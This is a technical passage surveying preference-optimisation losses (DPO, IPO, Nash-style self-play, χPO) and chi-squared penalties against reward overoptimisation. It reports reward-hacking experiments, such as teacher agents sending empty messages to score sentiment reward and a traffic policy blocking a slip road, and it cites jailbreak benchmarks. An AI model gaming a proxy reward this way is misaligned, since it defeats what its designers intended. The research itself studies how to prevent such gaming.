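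Setting Ψ to the log-odds, Ψ(q) = log(q/(1 − q)), recovers RLHF and DPO. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of preferring y to y′ are r(y) − r(y′), so g(y) is r(y) minus a constant that does not affect the optimum.

RLHF and DPO maximise the average log-odds of winning a comparison, and log-odds have no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 73% adds about 1 to its log-odds, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.6%. The second improvement hardly matters to users, but it raises the objective about as much as the first.

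### When one response always wins

If A beats B in every recorded comparison, the log-odds are infinite. They remain infinite when divided by β, so the DPO optimum gives B a probability of zero however large β is. This can happen even when people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A, three people asked independently will all choose A about half the time.

Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Preference Optimization*, found the same fault in the DPO variants that replace KL with another f-divergence.

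RLHF is less prone to this problem. Its reward model would also need an infinite reward gap between A and B to fit the data perfectly, but engineers regularise reward models, so the fitted gap stays finite and the KL penalty can still counteract it. Azar's team point out that DPO loses this protection by removing the reward model.

They demonstrated the fault with three responses, comparing each pair once. A beat B, B beat C, and A beat C. They trained a policy with one adjustable number per response for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The policy trained with DPO ended up always giving A, at every β they tried. In another dataset one response never won, and DPO reduced its probability to zero. They expect this second case to be common in real data, where most possible responses appear rarely or not at all.

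### Deriving the IPO loss

A bounded Ψ removes the problem, and the simplest choice is the identity, Ψ(q) = q. The reward g(y) is then the response's *win rate* w(y), its average chance of beating a response drawn from μ. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the optimal policy can change the ratio of two responses' probabilities by a factor of at most exp(1/β).

The next step follows the derivation of DPO. Write h for the log-ratio gap between two responses,

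h(y, y′) = log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(y′)/π₀(y′)).

At the optimum, the normalising constant cancels, leaving h(y, y′) = (w(y) − w(y′))/β. One could train the policy by minimising the squared difference between the two sides, but the win rates are unknown, so Azar and colleagues replace w(y) − w(y′) with the recorded choice, which is 1 if the person chose y and 0 otherwise.

For any single pair, this substitution is wrong on average, but it works over the whole dataset because h is a term for y minus a term for y′. Averaging over y′ turns the chance that y beats one particular response into y's win rate against μ.

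Each comparison appears in the loss twice, once in each order, with a target of 1/β for h(y⁺, y⁻) and 0 for h(y⁻, y⁺). Since h(y⁻, y⁺) = −h(y⁺, y⁻), the average of the two squared errors is

½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + a constant,

where h now means h(y⁺, y⁻). The IPO loss is therefore

L(π) = average of (h(y⁺, y⁻) − 1/(2β))².

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but the IPO loss is lowest at a gap of 1/(2β), so training shrinks any larger gap. With β = 0.1 the target gap is 5 nats, which means the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's is about 148 times its value under the reference policy.

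With two responses that start out equally likely, the exact optima give A these probabilities:

| β | DPO, 80% prefer A | IPO, 80% prefer A | DPO, A always wins | IPO, A always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.1 | 0.999999 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.993 |

The same β also has different effects in the two methods. IPO stays closer to the reference model even when preferences are mixed, so comparing the two at equal β mostly measures the difference in regularisation strength.

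### What changes and what stays the same

DPO and IPO differ more in how strongly they favour responses than in which responses they favour. If the minimum of the DPO loss is finite and the policy can take any form, each response's predicted win rate against μ at that minimum equals its actual win rate. A higher implicit reward means a higher predicted win rate, so DPO's implicit rewards rank responses by win rate, as IPO's rewards do.

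This casts doubt on an example in which Azar et al. report that, with four responses and β = 0.1, IPO favoured a response that beat each of the others 75% of the time, while DPO favoured one that beat a single rival 99% of the time but usually lost to the other two. If all pairs are sampled equally, the first response has an average win rate of 0.69 and the second 0.50, counting a comparison with itself as a tie. The exact DPO optimum would therefore also favour the first. The reported difference probably comes from uneven sampling or incomplete training.

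Unlike DPO, IPO sets the same target gap for every pair. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises this for pushing too hard on pairs with a weak preference and too little on pairs with a strong one. The criticism does not hold when each pair has many labels, because conflicting labels lower the average target. If 80% of people prefer A, for example, the average target falls from 0.5/β to 0.3/β. With one label per pair, IPO can learn how strong a preference is only by generalising from similar pairs.

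Like DPO, IPO depends on coverage. Its optimum is unique only if the compared responses include every response the reference policy can produce.

Hu and colleagues also prove that no loss in a broad family containing DPO and IPO can improve the policy on prompts where the reference policy is poor without making it worse on prompts where the reference is already ideal. They call a policy ideal if it gives responses in proportion to people's preferences. Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and the reference already gives A 73% of the time. With β = 1, DPO raises this to 88% and IPO to 77%. Whether this is a fault depends on the goal, since an objective that maximises reward is supposed to favour the better response more than people's choices do. They prefer proportionality, and one of their losses fits the policy to a weighted average of human preferences and the reference policy's preferences.

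### When no score can represent preferences

Suppose three people rank responses A, B and C. The first ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The pooled preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

No set of scores can produce this cycle. A two-to-one preference has log-odds of log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the score would have to fall by 0.69 at each step from A to B, B to C, and C back to A. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair.

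Preferences can also violate the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. If 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C, the log-odds are about 1 for each pair, so the model requires log-odds of about 2 for A over C, or 88%. If only 73% prefer A to C, no set of scores fits all three percentages, even though the majority preferences clearly rank A first and C last.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure such violations. Write ℓ(y, y′) for the log-odds of preferring y to y′. The *triangle-curl* is

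I = average of [ℓ(y₁, y₂) + ℓ(y₂, y₃) + ℓ(y₃, y₁)]²,

with the three responses drawn independently from the distribution that supplies the comparisons. Differences in score always cancel around a triangle, so I is zero if preferences follow Bradley-Terry. Wills's team prove the converse too: if I is zero, suitable scores exist. In the cycle above, the bracket is 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08 in one direction and −2.08 in the other. With the three responses equally likely, two draws in nine contain all of them, and the others contribute nothing, so I ≈ 0.96.

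The paper then bounds the *excess loss*, the difference between the lowest achievable DPO loss and the lowest loss of a predictor that can assign any probability to any pair. The upper bound has two parts. One depends on how well the network can approximate the best-fitting scores, and shrinks as the network grows. The other is I/24, which depends only on people's preferences. If all preference probabilities and all the model's predictions lie between δ and 1 − δ, the excess loss is also at least δ²I/6. For the cycle, the lower bound is about 0.018, the upper bound is about 0.040, and the actual excess loss is 0.038.

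Making the model larger therefore cannot remove this part of the error. The same holds for a separate reward model, which also predicts preferences from differences in score. Gopalan's team studied a different limit, where scores exist but the policy is too restricted to represent them.

The scores can still lead to good decisions when the loss has a floor. In the example where all three preferences are 73%, the best-fitting scores rank A above B above C, so they predict the majority's choice for every pair. The theory also excludes unanimous preferences, the case that motivated IPO, because their log-odds are infinite.

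IPO cannot represent a preference cycle either, since its log-ratio gaps also sum to zero around any loop of three responses. It avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption by basing its target on each response's win rate against μ, which is defined whatever pattern the preferences follow.

There is little evidence on how often real preferences violate Bradley-Terry. Measuring this requires at least three responses to the same prompt and repeated judgements of each pair, which most datasets lack. Wills and colleagues list a method for estimating triangle-curl from data as future work.

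Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored responses on several attributes. After filtering, they had 118 tables with cycles and 4,924 with a consistent order in which preferences grow stronger the further apart two responses rank. The 2% share of cycles is a product of how the tables were built. The team picked an attribute at random for each pair of responses, so one pair might be compared on helpfulness and the next on verbosity. If they had used one attribute throughout a table, their formula would have made the table follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

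### The choice of sampled responses changes the optimum

A response's win rate depends on μ, the distribution from which its opponents are sampled. In the two-to-one cycle with even sampling, every response has a win rate of one half, so the IPO optimum is the reference policy. If the preferences stay the same but 60% of the sampled responses are A and 20% each are B and C, C has the highest win rate because it beats A. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the optimal policy then produces C 56% of the time, A 29% and B 15%.

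Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO always favour a response that beats every other. If A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time, then even sampling gives B a win rate of 63% and A only 53%, because B beats C so often. A has the higher win rate only if C makes up less than a ninth of the sampled responses. Whenever a response that beats every other exists, some sampling distribution makes IPO favour it, and the distributions used in the proof give more weight to better responses.

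If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, IPO ranks responses correctly relative to the reference policy, whatever the sampling distribution μ. But the sizes of the gaps between responses depend on μ, while DPO's optimum does not. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption therefore has a drawback when the assumption is true. Chen's team also show that, under further conditions on the preferences, sampling better responses more often widens the gaps between them, which makes the policy less varied.

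### Looking for an equilibrium

One way to avoid choosing μ is to compare the policy with its own responses. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, two policies π₁ and π₂ play a game. The payoff to π₁ is

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − β KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + β KL(π₂ ‖ π₀),

where the first term is the chance that a person prefers a response from π₁ to one from π₂. The payoff to π₂ is the same with the roles exchanged. The goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of policies that neither side can improve by changing its own. Both sides play the same policy there, and it satisfies

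π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/β).

This is the IPO optimum with π in place of μ. Because π appears on both sides, no direct formula gives π, so training has to search for it.

In the two-to-one cycle with a uniform reference, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. A policy that favoured A would lose to one that favoured C. In the example where A narrowly beats both other responses, the equilibrium approaches always giving A as β shrinks, while IPO with even sampling approaches always giving B.

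Self-play preference optimization trains a policy against its own current version to find the equilibrium. Nash-MD, developed by Munos's team, instead uses an opponent that mixes the current policy π with the reference policy π₀, with probabilities proportional to π(y)^(1−m) π₀(y)^m. A larger m moves the opponent closer to the reference, and m = 0 gives plain self-play.

*Online IPO* works like online DPO but uses the IPO loss. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove that its average gradient points in the same direction as self-play's, so training can settle only at the Nash equilibrium. Unlike self-play, online IPO adjusts the probabilities of both responses in a pair, which can make the updates less noisy.

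They also propose IPO-MD, which draws both responses from the Nash-MD mixture. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes online IPO and Nash-MD as equivalent, but the equivalence is exact only when m = 0. When m is positive, IPO-MD, rather than online IPO, converges to the same policy as Nash-MD, though the two methods reach it differently.

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Chen and colleagues analysed a pipeline that solves the IPO problem exactly, uses the resulting policy to generate new comparisons, and repeats. In the two-to-one cycle, with a fixed uniform reference and all samples from the latest policy, the equilibrium is unstable if β is below about 0.096. The policy then keeps shifting towards whichever response beats its current most probable one. If each round also uses the latest policy as its reference,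 the equilibrium is unstable at every β.

When preferences have a consistent order, the same resets lead to collapse instead, as they do in RLHF with a KL penalty. A fixed reference, a larger β and some samples from an older source all counteract both oscillation and collapse. In simulations on the HelpSteer tables, weakening these safeguards increased oscillation and concentration.

### Does the better-founded loss perform better?

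Azar's team tested IPO only on problems with three or four responses and left language models to future work. Calandriello's team ran a larger test on a 770-million-parameter model that summarised news articles. They used a 3-billion-parameter preference model to judge the training pairs and PaLM 2 to judge the final summaries. They tried five values of β for each preference method, then trained each method at its best setting with three random seeds.

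Online IPO's summaries beat online DPO's in 60.8% of comparisons judged by PaLM 2, with a standard deviation of 3.8 points across pairs of seeds. They beat Nash-MD's in 62.1% of comparisons and those from ordinary reinforcement learning on a reward model in 79.1%. The last figure is probably inflated, because the team chose the other methods' checkpoints by how well they did against the model trained with reinforcement learning.

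These results favour IPO, but they give less support to the theory behind it. Nash-MD also avoids the Bradley-Terry assumption and aims for a similar equilibrium, yet it did no better than online DPO, which won 52% of their comparisons. Less noisy updates may explain IPO's lead better than the choice of objective does. The team also found that the two losses performed similarly at small β, but IPO's score fell faster as β grew. This would be expected if the same β keeps IPO closer to the reference.

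A more recent comparison was nearly a tie. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to resist harmful requests while a second model learned to disguise them. A judge model compared pairs of responses, and the team ran the whole procedure with each loss:

| Test | Before training | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
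| Arena-Hard (chat quality, higher is better) | 55.5 | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions, higher is better) | 29.4 | 30.7 | 29.2 |
| HarmBench (successful attacks, %) | 31.6 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak (successful attacks, %) | 69.6 | 8.5 | 7.8 |
| DAN (successful attacks, %) | 36.3 | 10.3 | 13.0 |

Two other choices mattered far more. With the DPO loss, generating responses from the latest policy instead of a moving average of recent ones raised the attack success rate on HarmBench from 4.7% to 19.9%. When the judge scored each response separately instead of comparing the two directly, the rate was 14.1%. Paulus and colleagues suspect that separate scores are easier for a model to exploit. If so, part of the benefit of avoiding reward scores comes from having the judge compare responses directly, which is also possible with DPO.

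Which loss works better may also depend on how engineers choose the data. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several ways of selecting response pairs. The DeltaQwen method worked well enough with DPO on common tasks but much worse with IPO. Random selection worked very well with IPO, but only with large datasets.

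## Chi-squared penalties derived from the limits of the KL penalty

In RLHF, the KL penalty is meant to keep the policy close to responses that the reward model scores accurately. This protects against a wrong reward only if a policy with a small KL divergence from the reference cannot gain much from the reward model's errors. Researchers have shown, through both experiments and proofs, that it sometimes can. Attempts to prove a guarantee that covers these cases lead directly to chi-squared divergence, a different measure of distance.

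### What the penalty changed in early experiments

In 2022, Gao and colleagues trained policies against small proxy reward models and scored the results with the larger gold model that had labelled the proxies' training data. They measured the extent of optimisation by the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. As the divergence grew, the proxy reward kept rising, but the gold model's score rose, peaked and then fell. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes the curve of the gold score as roughly quadratic with a negative leading coefficient.

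Gao's team also ran reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty. The penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given divergence, but the true reward at that divergence did not measurably improve. The penalty worked like stopping training early. We can infer little about current models from the position of the peak, but it still matters why true reward falls at moderate divergences, where the penalty is supposed to help, and the experiments left that question open.

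### Rare responses with enormous rewards

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error, and ask how often the error is very large. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than exp(−at) for every positive a as t grows. Financial returns are an example, while a normal distribution is light-tailed.

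If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL cost. The construction picks a high threshold t and raises the chance of scoring above it to c/t. Responses above the threshold score at least t, so this adds about c or more to the expected reward. Suppose that the average reward is 0 and that the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³. With c = 10, the figures are:

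| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t, reference | Chance of exceeding t, new policy | Gain in expected proxy reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻² | at least 10 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | at least 10 | 0.0003 |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence toward zero while keeping the gain. For a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, the change in the first row would require a KL divergence of about 5,000 nats.

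The policy in the second row behaves like the reference except in one response out of 100,000. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the true reward is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the divergence goes to zero. They call unlimited proxy reward with no gain in true reward *catastrophic Goodhart*. The derivation of the tilted distribution also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the normalising constant Z is infinite at every β and the penalised objective has no maximum.

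The result for light tails is much more favourable. If the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, then the true reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as β shrinks. This can fail without independence. Kwa's team give an example in which the true reward V is normal with variance 1, and the error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and averages zero at every V, but very high proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre responses with large positive errors. The paper gives the limit of the average true reward as 0. It should be 1, because among the mediocre responses those with V near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score, but in either case the average true reward stays bounded as β shrinks.

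To find out which case applies to real reward models, the team used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were close to normally distributed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the distribution was ambiguous for Starling and close to normal for a smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B. Since sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, the team also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

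These reward models therefore look light-tailed, although a stronger search might find worse sequences. With light tails, catastrophic Goodhart is unlikely to explain what Gao's team saw. Kwa and colleagues suspect the cause was dependence between error and quality, as in their example, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF works. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, and training may never find them. Capping the reward would rule them out, but for a task such as trading, where rare large losses matter, the cap would make the reward wrong.

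### A reference policy that only imitates

The reference policy is trained to imitate people's writing, but it gives some probability to things people would never write. A policy can therefore have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and a large one from human writing. If people never write a certain response and the reference policy writes it one time in a thousand, a policy identical to the reference policy has zero KL divergence from it but infinite KL divergence from human writing.

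Cohen and colleagues prove that the gap can be serious for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more prior weight. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any hypothesis about how people behave, and write a twin that agrees with it until some event that has never happened before, then switches to maximising the reward.
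2. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the twin's program is only slightly longer, say by 20 bits. Its prior weight is then about a millionth of the original's.
3. Until the event happens, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative weight.
4. After the event, the imitator still gives reward-maximising behaviour a probability of about one in a million. A policy can adopt that behaviour for about 14 nats over its whole lifetime.

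More training data helps only by using up the simple events that have not yet happened, and the team proves that this process is extremely slow. The theorem assumes an ideal Bayesian imitator, so it does not apply directly to real language models.

The team looked for the same pattern in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. They trained an agent built on this model to play the teacher in a conversation, with the base model as the student. A sentiment classifier rewarded the teacher for positive replies on a scale from 0 to 1. Because a constant penalty was hard to tune, they gave the agent a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token episode.

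The agents learned to send the student empty messages. The student tends to send an empty reply, which the classifier rates as neutral and rewards with 0.5. The agents used most of their KL budget on the first few empty messages. After that, the base model continued the pattern by itself, so further empty messages added little KL divergence. The agents with a 20-nat budget also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into an episode. GPT-3.5-turbo rated the untrained model's teaching above that of the 20-nat agents in 88.7% of comparisons, and above that of the 10-nat agents in 84.7%.

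A behaviour that uses 10 nats of the KL budget has a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the base model. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers repeatedly ignore students in even that share of real conversations, so the agent's behaviour had probably diverged further from real people's than from the base model's. In longer episodes with the same total budget, the agent was silent at least as often, although the average divergence per token was lower. The team therefore advise engineers to track total divergence instead of the average per token. The evidence comes from six training runs with a deliberately crude reward. The team discarded a seventh run because it had learned too little.

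Their proposed remedy keeps the KL penalty but changes the reference policy to a different kind of imitator. This imitator would give each action the lowest probability it has under any plausible hypothesis about the people being imitated, and would ask for help when the hypotheses disagree. If the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, a policy that stays close to this imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the people. Nobody yet knows how to build such an imitator at the scale of a language model.

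### Deriving a penalty from a correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, keep the ordinary reference policy and ask which penalty would guarantee that true reward improves. They first define a proxy as reasonable if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the reference policy's behaviour. Elsewhere the two rewards can differ by any amount. A reward model fitted to the reference policy's responses usually qualifies. If its mean squared error on those responses is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, r is at least 1 − ε. They define reward hacking as optimising a policy for such a proxy and getting less true reward than the reference policy earns.

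The derivation standardises both rewards. From each, subtract its average under the reference policy π₀ and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the results z for the true reward and z̃ for the proxy. The correlation r is the average of z z̃ under π₀. Now split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder:

z̃ = r z + e.

Under the reference policy, e has mean 0, is uncorrelated with z and has variance 1 − r². For a new policy π, taking averages and rearranging gives

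E_π[z] = ( E_π[z̃] − E_π[e] ) / r.

The left side is the gain in true reward over the reference, measured in standard deviations. Training can measure E_π[z̃], so the only unknown is the average remainder. Since e averages zero under π₀, subtracting that average changes nothing:

E_π[e] = Σ (π(y) − π₀(y)) e(y) = Σ [ √π₀(y) e(y) ] × [ (π(y) − π₀(y)) / √π₀(y) ].

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits a sum of products to the square root of one sum of squares times the other:

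E_π[e] ≤ √( Σ π₀(y) e(y)² ) × √( Σ (π(y) − π₀(y))² / π₀(y) ).

The first factor is √(1 − r²). The sum in the second is the *chi-squared divergence* χ²(π ‖ π₀), which also equals the average of π(y)/π₀(y) under π, minus 1. Putting the pieces together,

E_π[z] ≥ (1/r) ( E_π[z̃] − √(1 − r²) √χ²(π ‖ π₀) ).

Maximising the right side is equivalent to maximising the proxy reward minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). If the proxy is perfectly correlated with the true reward, λ is zero and there is no penalty. If training raises the right side above zero, the true reward must have improved.

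KL divergence cannot replace chi-squared in this bound. Suppose the reference policy gives some response one time in a million and the new policy gives it 1% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, but the chi-squared divergence is about 100. An error of 900 standard deviations on that response adds only 0.81 to the variance of e under the reference policy, but adds 9 to the average of e under the new policy. The bound permits this increase, since √0.81 × √100 = 9. In the heavy-tailed example above, raising the threshold from a thousand to a million lowers the KL divergence from 0.15 to 0.0003 nats, while the chi-squared divergence rises from 10⁵ to 10⁸. The bound requires the rewards to have finite variance, so it does not cover the heaviest tails.

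The three-response example from the first section shows the practical difference. The proxy rewards of A, B and C are 0, 1 and 3, and the true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, which gives r ≈ 0.27.

| Policy | A | B | C | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| KL penalty, β = 1 | 0.14 | 0.30 | 0.56 | 1.98 | 0.30 |
| KL penalty, best β for true reward (3.3) | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
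| Chi-squared penalty at the derived strength | 0 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 1.89 | 0.56 |

For the last policy, the bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.09, and the actual gain is 0.16. KL multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with reward. The chi-squared factor grows linearly instead and is zero when the reward is low enough, which limits C's probability and reduces A's to zero. The example favors chi-squared because A is bad by both measures.

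The derived strength also depends on r, which designers cannot compute without the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues also construct cases where no policy can raise the bound above zero, even though a better policy exists, because a policy cannot choose which prompts it receives. In these cases, maximising the bound gives the reference policy or one at least as good.

### Tasks with many steps

In a task with many steps, π and π₀ in the bound stand for the policies' *occupancy measures*, which describe how often each policy visits each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. The usual penalty compares only the actions that two policies would choose in the same state, so it can miss gradual drift. In a simulator of type 1 diabetes, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference at every step has a similar action distribution, but the patient's glucose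 ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw's team prove that no penalty on action distributions from the f-divergence family, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee an improvement in general.

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a large simulation, so the team estimate the ratio they need with a *discriminator*. This is a network that learns to tell the current policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancies. Its exponential, averaged over the current policy's visits, minus 1, is the chi-squared divergence. Each round of training then has four steps:

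1. Run both policies and collect the states and actions they visit.
2. Update the discriminator.
3. Subtract λ/√χ² times the estimated ratio from each proxy reward.
4. Update the policy with PPO on the adjusted rewards.

The exponential makes the estimates unstable, and training crashed when the penalty was not clipped. The team clipped the penalty and dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end when estimating the divergence.

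They tested the method, occupancy-regularized policy optimization, in three simulators with a known true reward. In the traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the true reward falls with commuting time. An unpenalised policy parks a car on the motorway's slip road, so that the traffic on the main road never has to slow down for merging cars. The pandemic proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions, and the glucose proxy puts the price of insulin first. The figures are median true rewards over five runs, and values closer to zero are better:

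| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| KL on occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

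Most of the improvement comes from comparing occupancies instead of actions. Switching from KL to chi-squared adds much less, and in the pandemic simulator KL on the states alone gave the best result (−10.24, against −10.68 for chi-squared). The researchers chose the best penalty strength for each method using the true reward, which designers of a real system could not do. Chi-squared worked across a wider range of strengths, which matters more when the true reward is not available for tuning.

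For a chatbot that writes one response to a prompt, the two kinds of comparison are the same, so the penalties differ only in their choice of divergence. The team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Across nine penalty strengths spanning a factor of 100, chi-squared beat the reference at five and KL at two.

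GPT-4o-mini also compared the trained models' responses with the reference policy's. The median win rate was only slightly higher with chi-squared (52.8%) than with KL (51.5%), but the five runs varied much more with KL. Win rates ranged from 52.0% to 54.0% with chi-squared and from 11.9% to 53.8% with KL, because the model in one KL run had hacked the reward.

However, this experiment tested a forward KL penalty instead of the usual reverse KL penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues added both the KL and chi-squared penalties directly to the loss, where their KL estimator, k3, acts as a forward KL penalty. Applying Tang and Munos's calculation to the chi-squared estimator gives the same forward KL penalty plus half the chi-squared divergence. So the experiment shows that adding a chi-squared term to a forward KL penalty helped a small model, but not how chi-squared compares with a correctly implemented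 reverse KL penalty.

### The exact worst case

The bound from Cauchy-Schwarz is safe but loose. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, calculated the exact worst case over all true rewards that have correlation r with the proxy. Their result amounts to splitting the true reward instead of the proxy, as z = r z̃ + u, where u is uncorrelated with the proxy under the reference policy. The lowest possible gain in true reward, in standard deviations, is

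r E_π[z̃] − √(1 − r²) √( χ²(π ‖ π₀) − E_π[z̃]² ).

The new term under the root removes the part of the policy's movement that the proxy accounts for. If a policy multiplies each response's probability by 1 + εz̃(y), then E_π[z̃] = ε and χ² = ε², so the penalty vanishes and the true reward rises by exactly εr, by the definition of correlation. Changing probabilities in proportion to the proxy is therefore safe as long as none would become negative. The tilted distribution does nearly the same when β is large, since exp(x) is close to 1 + x for small x. The danger comes when that approximation becomes inaccurate.

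In the three-response example, maximising the worst case gives B 57% and C 43%, for a true reward of 0.57. This is little different from the 0.56 from the earlier bound. For the policy trained with KL at β = 1, the earlier bound allowed true reward to fall by up to 0.12. The exact worst case is a fall of 0.098, which equals the actual fall.

Liu and colleagues report that policies trained this way had better worst-case rewards than those trained with occupancy-regularized policy optimization in all five environments they tested, as expected from a method that optimises the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations between proxy and true reward, which is better evidence that the method is useful. A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This narrows the set of possible rewards, and designers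 can see from the weights of the worst one which features a policy is vulnerable to. Both versions still need a value for r, which the designer has to choose by judging how good the proxy is. A lower value makes the policy more cautious about relying on the proxy.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) brought the same divergence into DPO in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*. They wanted a method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons and stays reliable when coverage is poor.

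DPO works because the optimal policy under a KL penalty reveals the reward, up to a constant. For a penalty built from another f-divergence, written Σ π₀(y) f(π(y)/π₀(y)), the corresponding identity is

r(y) = β f′(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant for the prompt.

For KL, f′ is the logarithm plus a constant, which gives DPO. Chi-squared alone does not work, because its optimum can give a response zero probability, as it did with A in the table above. The identity then fails for that response. Huang's team therefore penalise the sum of KL and half the chi-squared divergence. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and f′ becomes

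φ(ρ) = ρ + log ρ, where ρ = π(y)/π₀(y).

Chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) is DPO with φ(ρ) in place of log ρ, which changes one line of code. It also clips the difference in implicit reward between the two responses.

The extra ρ limits how far the policy can move. Suppose β = 1 and the preferred response needs an implicit reward 10 points above that of a response whose probability has not changed. DPO has to multiply the preferred response's probability, relative to the reference, by about 22,000, while χPO has to multiply it by only 8.8. In the three-response example, the combined penalty with β = 0.5 gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.45 and 0.39. The KL penalty alone, with the same β, gives C a probability of 0.92. With a very small β, C still gets nearly all the probability under the combined penalty, so χPO delays overoptimization but does not prevent it.

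Huang and colleagues describe the method as a form of *pessimism*, a principle from research on learning from fixed data. A pessimistic learner judges each option by the worst value that the data still allow. If the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses is ε, its average error on another policy's responses is at most about ε√(1 + χ²). An ideal pessimist would subtract this error bar from every policy's estimated reward. χPO subtracts a multiple of χ² without the root, which serves the same purpose because

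ε√χ² ≤ βχ² + ε²/(4β)

for any positive β. The penalty therefore covers the error bar up to a constant, and the constant shrinks as the data grow. A larger β makes the constant smaller but costs more true reward when the reward model was right all along. The team also prove that a χPO policy is optimal for the penalised objective under its own implicit reward, so the method is pessimistic even though it never fits a separate reward model.

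With n comparisons and a suitable β, the trained policy is guaranteed to fall short of any other policy by at most a constant times √((1 + χ²)/n), where χ² is the other policy's divergence from the reference. This guarantee requires good coverage of only that other policy, whereas DPO needs global coverage. Huang's team also prove that adding a supervised term to DPO, a common repair, does not give this guarantee in general.

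The constant is a serious limitation because it grows as exp(2R), where R is the range of the true reward. For R = 5, it is again about 22,000. The team trace the exponential to the Bradley-Terry model, in which people's choices reveal little about the size of a very large difference in reward. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the optimal policy and that its implicit rewards are bounded. For general preferences, with no underlying score, the team prove that no method can achieve a guarantee based on one policy's coverage.

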